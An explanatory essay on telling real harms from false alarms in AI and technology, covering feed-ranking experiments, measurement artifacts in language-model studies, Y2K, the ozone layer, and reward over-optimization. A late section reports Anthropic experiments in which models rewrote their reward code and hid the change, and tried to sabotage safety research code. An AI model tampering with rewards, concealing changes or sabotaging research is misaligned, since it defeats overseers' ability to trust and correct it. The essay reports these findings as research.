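| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth toward the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

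The team equates these shifts with about three years of change in the American public. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The final survey took place the day after the study ended, so it is unknown how long the effects lasted.

The experiment shows that a ranking system can affect polarization, but not that training for engagement does so. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts received no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts received more than non-political ones. Removing hostile posts had no significant effect on how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. A company could perhaps reduce hostility in its feed without losing much engagement.

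### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier's team tested X's own ranking algorithm by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had only turned those platforms' algorithms off.

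Turning the algorithm on moved users' opinions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Users who switched to it were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

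Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then stayed in their feeds even in chronological order. This would also explain why turning off the algorithm on Facebook had changed so little. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who keep the default, and the researchers could adjust only for measured differences, such as age and education.

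Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization. For people who turned the algorithm on, the estimated effect on a combined measure of the two was −0.004 standard deviations. The shift in opinion could still have increased disagreement between the parties, because it seemed to occur among Republicans and independents but not Democrats. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

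X's algorithm changes many things besides the number of hostile posts, which may explain why it had no effect on hostility when Piccardi's experiment found one. It showed users more entertainment and far fewer posts from news organizations, for example, and some of these changes may have offset one another. Piccardi's team changed only the hostile posts, and did so during an election campaign.

The claim that engagement-trained feeds change attitudes within months is partly right, though not in the way the warning described. X's algorithm changed opinions on current issues, but no experiment on a platform's own ranking has detected an increase in affective polarization, so any such effect over a few months was probably minor. Facebook's emergency measures leave some doubt about what its ordinary feed would have done.

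### Polarization over decades

Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, according to Levi Boxell and colleagues, or roughly 0.026 a year and 0.0065 every three months. The smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan's experiment could reliably detect was 0.019, about three times the three-month growth. Even if Facebook had caused growth at the full national rate, a three-month experiment that removed its influence could have missed it. The comparison is approximate because the standard deviations come from different surveys and the growth was not steady.

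Short experiments also change the feeds of scattered individuals, while their friends, local politicians and newspapers stay the same. For example, if feeds reward politicians for being hostile, this affects everyone, including the control group and people who never use social media, so comparing users with different feeds would not detect it. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the X experiment suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks such a study lasts.

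Other evidence makes it unlikely that feeds were the main cause. American polarization had been rising for decades before social media existed. Boxell's team found that between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, especially older people. Several other rich countries became less polarized over the same decades, although their citizens also took up social media. This evidence doesn't rule out a moderate contribution, particularly after 2012, when algorithmically ranked feeds became much more common.

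The claim that feeds trained for engagement polarized whole societies is therefore unresolved. To settle it, researchers would have to vary the ranking for entire communities over several years, preferably starting with new users, and also measure the attitudes of people who don't use the platform. They would also need a record of every major change to the ranking, which companies do not publish.

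## Which reported side effects were produced by the measurement?

Some reported side effects are artifacts of the study that found them. The numbers in such a study are often correct, but the researchers were wrong about what the test could detect, how to score it, or how the model was trained. In the best-documented cases, other people repeated the test with different questions, scoring methods or models.

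### A test in which every answer was yes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to see whether updates meant to improve the models also made them worse at other things. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17,077, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated the GPT-4 figures and warned that more training can have unintended consequences.

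Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. They also gave the models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model can produce both published scores without any skill at identifying primes. The table shows the results for a model that ignores the number and says "prime" at a fixed rate.

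| | Says "prime" | Right on 500 primes | Right on 500 composites | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit in March | 97.6% of the time | 488 | 12 | 50% |
| Habit in June | 2.4% of the time | 12 | 488 | 50% |

A test made up only of primes shows a drop of 95 points, and a balanced test shows no change.

The March version of GPT-4 could probably recognize some composites. Chen's team later added 500 randomly chosen composites to the test, and on the expanded test GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If its score on the primes was the same as before, the March version must have recognized about 70% of the composites. That takes very little arithmetic, because about two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30, which leaves only about one composite in 20, and the March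 version did badly on those. The update may therefore have taken away an easy shortcut, but not the ability to test for primes, which neither version had shown. The March version would list the possible factors, skip the divisions and answer that the number was prime. The June version usually gave a one-word answer, although it was prompted to reason step by step.

The study's programming test had a different flaw. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed an online judge fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Unlike the March version, the June version put quotation marks around its code, a common way to format code in a chat, and the judge rejected anything that was not pure code. According to a user's post in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, 35 of the June programs passed without the extra marks, compared with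 26 of the March programs. With only 50 problems, this apparent improvement could be due to chance.

The updates did have side effects. Software that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have stopped working, and a prompt that produced a step-by-step answer in March usually produced a one-word reply in June. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mostly from pre-training, from its behavior, which fine-tuning can change quickly. The study found large changes in behavior, but the loss of mathematical and programming skill that readers inferred was an artifact of the measurement.

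### Blaming the wrong training method

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, posted in November 2022 by a researcher who writes as janus, described a model that kept giving the same answers. The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Mode collapse, unlike model collapse, is a loss of variety in a single model's outputs.

The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked it whether bugs are real, it replied that there was no one answer, in nearly the same words every time, and often gave its next token a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, its most likely answer was 97. The original GPT-3 spread its answers fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest.

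Several credible sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. The company had fine-tuned it to imitate answers that people had written or rated highly. In a correction to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus recalled describing the behavior as "due to RLHF" for months to dozens of people, none of whom objected. Reinforcement learning tends to favor whatever scores best, so RLHF was a plausible cause, and people seem to have accepted it without checking.

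A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The fixation on 97 was gone, and across four prompts the original model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the fine-tuned models. The post suggests this is because RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model's probabilities, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

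The follow-up also had a measurement problem, because it measured variety one token at a time. A commenter objected that a model can have many options for each word and still always reach the same outcome, and cited an RLHF model whose stories all ended in wedding parties. A token-by-token measure would miss this loss of variety.

Later studies that compared whole answers did find a loss of variety. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues trained the same model with supervised fine-tuning and with RLHF, and the RLHF version gave much less varied answers to a given prompt. The same year, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with a version trained on human feedback. Only the feedback-trained model made the essays significantly more alike. In 2025 Jiayi Zhang and colleagues traced part of the loss to the people who rate answers, who tend to prefer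 familiar-sounding text. Asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, so some of the lost variety is still in the model.

In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern attributes the loss of variety to instruction tuning as well as RLHF, and gives the example of chatbots that refuse to write unrhymed poems. The general warning that post-training (any training after pre-training) narrows a model's output came true. But the original example, a model's fixation on the number 97, was not evidence about RLHF, because a different kind of fine-tuning had produced it. A developer who relied on that example might have replaced RLHF with the kind of fine-tuning that caused the fixation.

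### Sycophancy and model size

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger language models were more sycophantic, even before RLHF. In one test, a user introduces herself as a researcher, gives her opinion of her field, and asks whether the model agrees with a claim about it. The larger models tended strongly to give the answer that matched her opinion.

The blogger nostalgebraist found it odd that a base model, one that has had only pre-training, would favor the user's opinion. Such a model predicts text, and nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant will agree with the user. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, nostalgebraist ran the test on OpenAI's base models. The largest GPT-3 agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and a newer base model 53.5%, where 50% means no preference. Agreement did not rise with size. A commenter reported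 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4, on 1,000 questions.

A researcher on the original paper suggested that the scoring might explain the difference. Anthropic's team had counted how often the model gave agreement the higher probability, while nostalgebraist had averaged the probabilities of agreement. A model that gives agreement a probability of 55% on every question scores 100% by the count but 55% by the average. But when nostalgebraist rescored the models by counting, the results were very similar. Another reader noticed that nostalgebraist's prompt lacked a phrase from Anthropic's version, "I believe the best answer is". Adding it raised one model's score to 56.7% and lowered the other's to 52.6%.

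Anthropic's finding was not necessarily an artifact. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found that sycophancy also rose with size in Google's PaLM models. Developers train base models on different text, and some websites contain more agreement than others, so sycophancy can rise with size in one company's models but not in another's. The OpenAI results still show that size alone does not make a base model sycophantic. Sycophancy did prove to be a real problem in post-trained models, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because of it in 2025.

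### Steady progress that looks like a jump

Several research groups reported that language models suddenly gain some abilities, which they called emergent, as the models grow. This raised the worry that pre-training a slightly larger model might produce a dangerous skill without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps usually come from how researchers score the models.

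Suppose a task requires L tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is

accuracy = p^L

while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). The table applies both formulas to a ten-digit answer, with one token per digit.

| Each digit right | Wrong digits, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
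| 60% | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the all-or-nothing score stays near zero for the first three rows and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the jump, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test and so appearing to have no ability at all.

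GPT-3 models of four sizes behaved much as the formula predicts. On multiplication and addition problems with answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. Schaeffer's team also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92% involved one of two all-or-nothing scores. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the team scored the models' probabilities instead of their final choices.

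Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use. Partial credit can also mislead. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that under the measure Schaeffer's team used for arithmetic, answering 2724 instead of 9724 is an error in one token, although the answer is off by 7,000.

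The same survey questions a formula that Schaeffer's team used to find jumps. The formula divides the total change in score by the square root of the median squared change from one model size to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total change is 85 points. The squared changes are 25, 100 and 4,900, so the median is 100, its square root is 10, and the result is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, even though the score rose 70 points between the last two models.

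Some sudden changes also remain when the metric is changed. Wei gives the example of transcribing words into phonetic symbols, where the curve of prediction error changes slope sharply at a certain model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, all three stayed at 25%, the score expected from guessing, until their error in predicting text fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The probability they gave to the right option followed the same pattern.

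A third measure, the Brier score, improved before that point. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. Du and colleagues caution that it can improve without any gain in knowledge. A smooth curve can therefore be as misleading as a sudden jump. For example, a model that puts 70% on a randomly chosen option and 10% on each of the other three has an expected Brier score of 1.02. If it learns only to be less confident and gives every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75.

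Chance in training may explain other jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. The results fell into two clusters even on a continuous score, so comparing one small model with one large one could show a jump simply because the large one had a lucky seed. However, the score was the error on each answer's worst token, so one bad token could still give an answer a poor score.

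Much of the apparent suddenness was an artifact of the measurement, especially in arithmetic. Even in Du's experiment, scores climbed gradually once they had started to rise. But the original worry was that new abilities would surprise people, and smooth curves reduce surprise only if people can use them to forecast. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that partial-credit scores from small models could predict when a large model would start to succeed. Also, a ten-step cyberattack works only if every step succeeds, so the last column of the table is the relevant one for that kind of risk.

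### Checks that expose artifacts

Most of these errors would have been cheap to catch.

1. Balance the test. Every possible answer should be correct equally often, and the study should report accuracy for each answer separately. A test of whether a model has become too cautious needs harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.
2. Score the same outputs in several ways, including one that gives partial credit and one that matches how people will use the model. If an effect appears under only one of them, the claim should specify which.
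3. Tune every version equally. Using one learning rate for two batch sizes made large batches look harmful, and the amount of safety that models lose in fine-tuning also depends on the settings.
4. Confirm how the developer trained the model. Open models with published copies from each training stage are best, because researchers can compare the copies before and after a single stage.
5. Repeat the test on models from other developers, and with reworded prompts.

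In a 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor listed sensitivity to prompts, contamination, and construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure) as three hard problems in evaluating language models. The prime-number test lacked construct validity, and testing more primes would not have fixed this.

Reports that a side effect is absent need the same five checks, since measuring one token at a time hid a real loss of variety. Even a result that passes all five may have a cause other than the suspected training practice if the models compared differ in more than one way. To rule that out, researchers have to train two copies of a model that differ only in that practice. University groups can afford to do this with small models, but only the developers can afford it with the largest ones.

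## How can a false alarm be told from a harm that was averted?

A predicted harm may not appear because people heeded a true warning in time, or because the warning was mistaken. Anyone who looks only at the outcome can't tell which happened, and may dismiss a warning that worked or praise one that was wrong.

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that leads people to prevent what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, its people repent, and God spares the city. The preparedness paradox is the mistake of concluding, after preparation has kept damage small, that the danger was small and the preparation unnecessary. The paradox is also an easy excuse, since anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the prediction prevented the harm.

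A short calculation shows how little the outcome reveals. Let h be the probability, before anyone knows the outcome, that the warning is true. Let e be the probability that the precautions would stop the harm if it is. When no harm appears, the probability that the warning was true becomes

he / (he + 1 − h)

If there was a 50% chance (h) that harm would have occurred without precautions, and the precautions had a 95% chance (e) of preventing it, then seeing no harm lowers the first chance only to 49%, which is almost no evidence either way. If e was only 10%, it falls to 9%. The absence of harm therefore counts strongly against a warning only when the precautions could not have done much, and the two sides usually disagree about how much they could have done.

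### Five tests

The most direct test is to remove the precaution and see whether the harm appears. For example, developers can fine-tune one copy of a model with its earlier training data mixed in and another without it. The test can mislead if the experimenters remove more than a careless developer would, or use a much smaller model than those in use. If the harm would be large or hard to reverse, nobody should run the test.

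Researchers can often compare people who took a precaution with people who did not. But the people most at risk tend to prepare most. Suppose a bank has 1,000 vulnerable programs and repairs 95% of them, while a shop has 20 and repairs none. If every unrepaired program fails, the bank has 50 failures and the shop has 20, so the repairs appear to have done harm. People who took no precautions may also benefit from other people's, as an unvaccinated child does in a vaccinated town.

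Timing is a third test, because a precaution can't have prevented a harm that was due before anyone took the precaution. For instance, Hosseinmardi's team found no systematic radicalization in browsing records that mostly predate YouTube's changes of January 2019, so those changes do not explain the finding. A precaution older than the warning may well prevent the harm, but the person who gave the warning should have taken it into account. The test is unreliable if nobody knows when the harm was due, or if people acted quietly before announcing anything.

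If a precaution works, more of it should usually mean less harm, but the benefit can level off. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, 250 examples of refusals undid part of the damage that fine-tuning had done to GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety, but 1,000 examples did no better. Someone who compared only 250 examples with 1,000 would have wrongly concluded that the refusals had no effect.

Finally, researchers can check whether each step of the proposed causal mechanism happens. This is often the only option when nobody can test what would have happened otherwise. But a real mechanism may be too weak to matter, or may operate only within a certain range. For instance, error can rise with the number of weights, as the warning about overfitting in large networks predicted, but it falls again beyond the double descent peak.

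### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. People feared that this would cut off power and water and wipe out bank records. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Organizations reported hundreds of computer problems after 1 January 2000, but none caused serious disruption.

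The economist John Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent worldwide on the Y2K bug was wasted. His main evidence was a comparison with countries that had done little. Italy had no significant failures, although its official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and neither did the countries of Eastern Europe, which almost entirely ignored the bug.

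Quiggin also used the timing of failures as evidence. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, as programs began to handle later dates, and 65% in 2000. Nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, so his best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero.

Zero is a reasonable best estimate, but it could be too low. If critical failures were independent and the expected number in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. Three in 1999 would correspond to between five and six in 2000, which is still far from a general collapse. However, many organizations had already repaired their systems by 1999, so that year's record does not show what would have happened without any repairs.

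Defenders of the Y2K spending disputed the comparison between countries. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) pointed out that developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argued that companies had distributed software patches worldwide, which also protected those who hadn't prepared. The Senate Special Committee added that many countries had made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realized, or had simply set their computers' clocks back.

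Some failures also went unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, as saying that many people abroad were too embarrassed to discuss them. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on the website of the international body that tracked the problem, although reliable news services had described many. Official counts were therefore too low, but nobody could have hidden a national blackout.

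Quiggin considered it absurd to call Italy too backward to be vulnerable. He argued that, among countries that used computers widely, those with the oldest systems should have suffered most. He also asked why Australia had not waited for other people's patches too, if those were enough. That is a good objection to Australia's spending, but it does not show that the bug was harmless, since somebody had to write the patches. Italy is also an imperfect example of an unprepared country, because it did repair critical systems, though most experts considered the repairs inadequate. Its experience is better evidence for making a small program of repairs than for making none.

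Tests on actual equipment are more informative. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), written by the former head of the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the bug, describes two examples. When Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999, the security system locked and let no one in or out, and the time clocks needed for payroll stopped working. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those, or 0.4% of the total, had faults. But Kraft would have had to stop any process that a faulty controller was running.

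Thomas also quotes a report on an aluminum plant whose control system shut down on the last day of 1996, damaging equipment, because its programmers had mishandled the leap year. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard what had happened and switched to manual control in time. Although the fault was not the two-digit year, the plants make an unusually good comparison because they had the same software and the same deadline, and only one had a warning.

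The most extreme Y2K predictions depended on the failure of chips that were built into equipment such as elevators and power stations and would have been very hard to replace. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of these chips would fail. According to the Senate Special Committee, tests in the last quarter of 1999 showed a failure rate of 0.001%, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times lower.

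Y2K therefore involved several warnings with different outcomes. The claim that chips would fail on a massive scale was a false alarm. Large organizations had real faults in their main software, and repairs averted at least some of the harm. The effect on most small businesses was minor. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had problems with the bug, but the public had noticed almost none of these problems.

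Even when a fault is real, fixing it in advance may not be worth the money, because it can be cheaper to fix after it appears. Quiggin accepts that the work prevented some relatively minor problems, and recommended advance repairs only for the few systems that an organization could not do without. He also notes that managers had little to lose by overspending. If nothing went wrong, they could credit their precautions, but if they had done nothing and a system failed, they could expect blame or a lawsuit.

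Both sides had reputations to protect. Thomas had worked on the repairs, and Quiggin had publicly predicted in 1999 that the bug might never cause problems. 25 years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A ban on CFCs in spray cans followed in the late 1970s, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which eventually ended most production. The massive ozone losses scientists had predicted did not occur.

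Comparing countries cannot show whether regulating CFCs averted harm, because those that kept using CFCs shared an atmosphere with those that stopped. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) therefore simulated a world without regulation, assuming that production of CFCs and similar gases grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. In its northern middle latitudes, the summer ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled by 2060.

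The study assumed that CFC production would grow by 3% a year, which was cautious. In a preprint, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2008) noted that production had been growing by 12–17% a year before 1974, and that an earlier simulation had assumed about 7%. Between 1974 and 2020, growth of 3% a year would have multiplied production by about 4, and growth of 7% by about 22.

The simulation's reliability depends on its model. When researchers gave the model the historical levels of the gases, it reproduced past ozone measurements well, with a few known errors. A simpler model that handles chemistry and air movements differently gave similar results for the unregulated world. But the main model took its sea temperatures from other simulations, so it left out the extra warming that CFCs, which are also greenhouse gases, would have caused. It also calculated chemistry only in the stratosphere, the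 layer that contains most of the ozone.

The assumption about people is harder to defend. In the simulation, nobody restricts CFCs for 91 years, even after a sixth of the world's ozone is gone. Governments would probably have acted at some point, so the simulation shows the effect of unrestricted production rather than what would have happened if Molina and Rowland had not published their warning.

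Evidence beyond the simulation also supports the case for an averted harm. Laboratory work and atmospheric measurements have confirmed that these gases destroy ozone, and a hole in the ozone layer had already begun to open over Antarctica each year. Molina and Rowland had not predicted this hole, which scientists later explained by reactions on cloud particles in the cold polar air. But the chlorine came from the gases they had warned about, so those gases were already doing serious damage. The evidence that harm was averted is therefore much stronger than for most of the Y2K repairs.

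### Training too hard against a reward model

In machine learning, researchers can often repeat training without a precaution to see whether the predicted harm appears, which was impossible for the ozone layer. One predicted harm is reward over-optimization. The reward model used in RLHF only approximates what people want, so if training pushes its score too high, the language model may exploit the reward model's mistakes and give worse answers.

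Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained language models to score well with the smaller ones. In reinforcement learning, true quality followed the formula

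R(d) = d(α − β log d)

d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, log is the natural logarithm, and R is the improvement over the starting model. The constant α reflects how much training helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's mistakes offset the gains. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| d | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 28 | 35 |
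|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.3 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so quality peaks when d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 10.3. It then falls, returning to its starting level when d = e^(α/β), or about 28, even though the model's score from the smaller reward model has kept rising. A developer can avert this harm by stopping training near d = 10.

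RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues left out this precaution in most of their runs. When they included it, it acted like early stopping, in that training ended closer to the starting model but quality at any given distance was no better. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Other precautions improved the curve itself. Larger reward models had a lower β, so quality peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, once there were more than about 2,000. One reward model did no better after four passes over the same comparisons than after one, but much better with four times as many comparisons.

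Developers can also train a new reward model partway through. Suppose the run to d = 28 is split into four stages of distance 7, each with a new reward model. Each stage adds 7 × (1 − 0.3 log 7), or about 2.9, for a total of about 11.7 instead of zero. This follows a calculation by Gao's team and assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, neither of which the team tested.

The formula for reinforcement learning is similar to one for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. A successful prediction is better evidence than a curve fitted to results already known.

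*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The paper tested a correction for overly long answers, which did not reduce over-optimization and might have made it worse. A precaution can therefore be in place without averting any harm.

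The best stopping point also varies between projects. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that it must depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the reward model. A developer who copies a limit from a project with far more comparisons could go past the peak in quality without noticing, because only fresh judgments of quality reveal the decline.

This makes reward over-optimization a well-supported case of a harm that precautions can avert. The main weakness of the evidence is that the experiment used a model in place of human raters. Gao and colleagues note that human raters sometimes prefer answers that only appear to be what they want, and that their experiment could not measure the resulting harm.

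### The alignment tax and model collapse

The same tests show that the alignment tax was an averted harm for some models and largely a false alarm for others. OpenAI trained GPT-3 both with and without pre-training data mixed in as a precaution, and the comparison shows that the tax was real and that the precaution averted most of it. Anthropic's larger models lost almost no performance without this precaution, so there was little harm to avert.

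The two companies' methods differed in too many other ways to be compared fairly. Changing the strength of a remedy within one model is more reliable. Lin's team did this by averaging the weights from before and after RLHF in different proportions.

In reasoning models, rewriting the safety examples prevented only part of the "safety tax", the loss of capability caused by safety training. Nobody outside the companies that make the latest commercial assistants can say how large this loss would be without the usual precautions, because measuring it would require a second version trained without those precautions.

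The removal test is misleading for model collapse. Models collapse when researchers discard the real data and usually don't when they keep it, but this doesn't show that keeping it averted a disaster. Developers kept their old web data long before anyone warned of model collapse, because they had no reason to throw it away, so in practice they were never at risk of the collapse that follows from replacing all real data.

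Filtering is more likely to have averted some harm, since training on unfiltered synthetic examples can make a model worse. To find out how much, a developer would have to train the same large model with and without filtering. Few researchers have measured whether models gradually lose rare words and facts, so that question remains open.

### Warnings that are still open

Some warnings are about conditions that are only beginning to arise. One is about reward tampering, in which a model changes the process that calculates its reward instead of doing its task. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that set its reward. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those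 it also tried to hide the change. A model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials.

The team measured these low rates of reward tampering before any training had rewarded the model for it. They don't show that tampering would stay rare, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more common. If each round of training doubled the odds of tampering, a rate of 0.14% would exceed 50% after ten rounds.

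In late 2025 another team at Anthropic studied reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained it to. In one test it tried to sabotage AI safety research code in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training improved its behavior in conversations but not in many longer tasks where it acted on its own.

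The later study shows that a low rate of tampering in 2024 was a poor basis for calling the whole danger minor. It does not show that normal training produces such behavior, since the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and told the model how to exploit them. Surprisingly, when the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the broader misbehavior disappeared. If companies adopt such instructions as a precaution and see no harm, they will need occasional small test runs without them to know whether they are still preventing anything.

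The curve for reward over-optimization has a similar limit. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curve might not hold for systems that could. A developer training a more capable system may therefore be wrong to rely on it to decide when to stop.

### When a "minor" verdict is final

Researchers can conclusively judge a predicted harm minor only for a particular practice and range of models. Developers must first have used the practice under the conditions described in the warning, for long enough that the harm should have appeared. Researchers must also have accounted for any precautions, preferably by testing what happens without them.

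To call a prediction a false alarm, researchers need studies that could have found the harm. If n independent trials produce no harmful result, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that a model tampers with its reward less than once in 10,000 trials, researchers would need about 30,000 trials with no cases. If the harm affects only a small group or a rare kind of data, all of those trials must involve that group or kind of data.

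A prediction also counts as a false alarm only if its mechanism gives no reason to expect a larger effect in more capable models. Reward tampering does not meet this condition, because a more capable model may be better at finding and changing the code that rewards it. The warning about feeds polarizing whole societies does not meet an earlier condition, because nobody has measured the effect over enough years.

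Adaptive overfitting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comes closest to meeting all these conditions. Researchers had reused both test sets for years, yet new test images showed little sign of the predicted damage, partly because the models were similar to one another. This settles the question for the way people used those benchmarks, but not for an automated system that submits thousands of models and uses every score to design the next one, which would be much closer to the worst case that Dwork and colleagues had in mind.

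## How often are warnings false in fields that have counted?

How seriously to take a new warning depends partly on how often earlier warnings were false. Most fields keep no record of this. Researchers have tried to reconstruct one for health and environmental regulation from lists of alleged false alarms, while the US National Weather Service checks every tornado warning it issues. The two counts give very different figures, mainly because they measure different things.

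### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive, a health scare or over-regulation, and accepted four as proven false positives. For their paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, they searched for cases and interviewed experts from universities, industry, think tanks and campaign groups. Critics of precautionary regulation argue that it leads governments to restrict many harmless things, and the paper looked for proven examples.

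The team used the two conditions from the opening section: a regulator had acted on the suspected risk, and there was "high confidence" in the later evidence of no harm. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as action, but funding further research did not.

The team relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, then on journal articles. If expert panels disagreed, it usually rejected the claim that the alarm was false. Hansen and Tickner's 2013 list of cases breaks down as follows.

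| Category | Cases | Reason for the verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | The hazard exists, and people or nature are exposed to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
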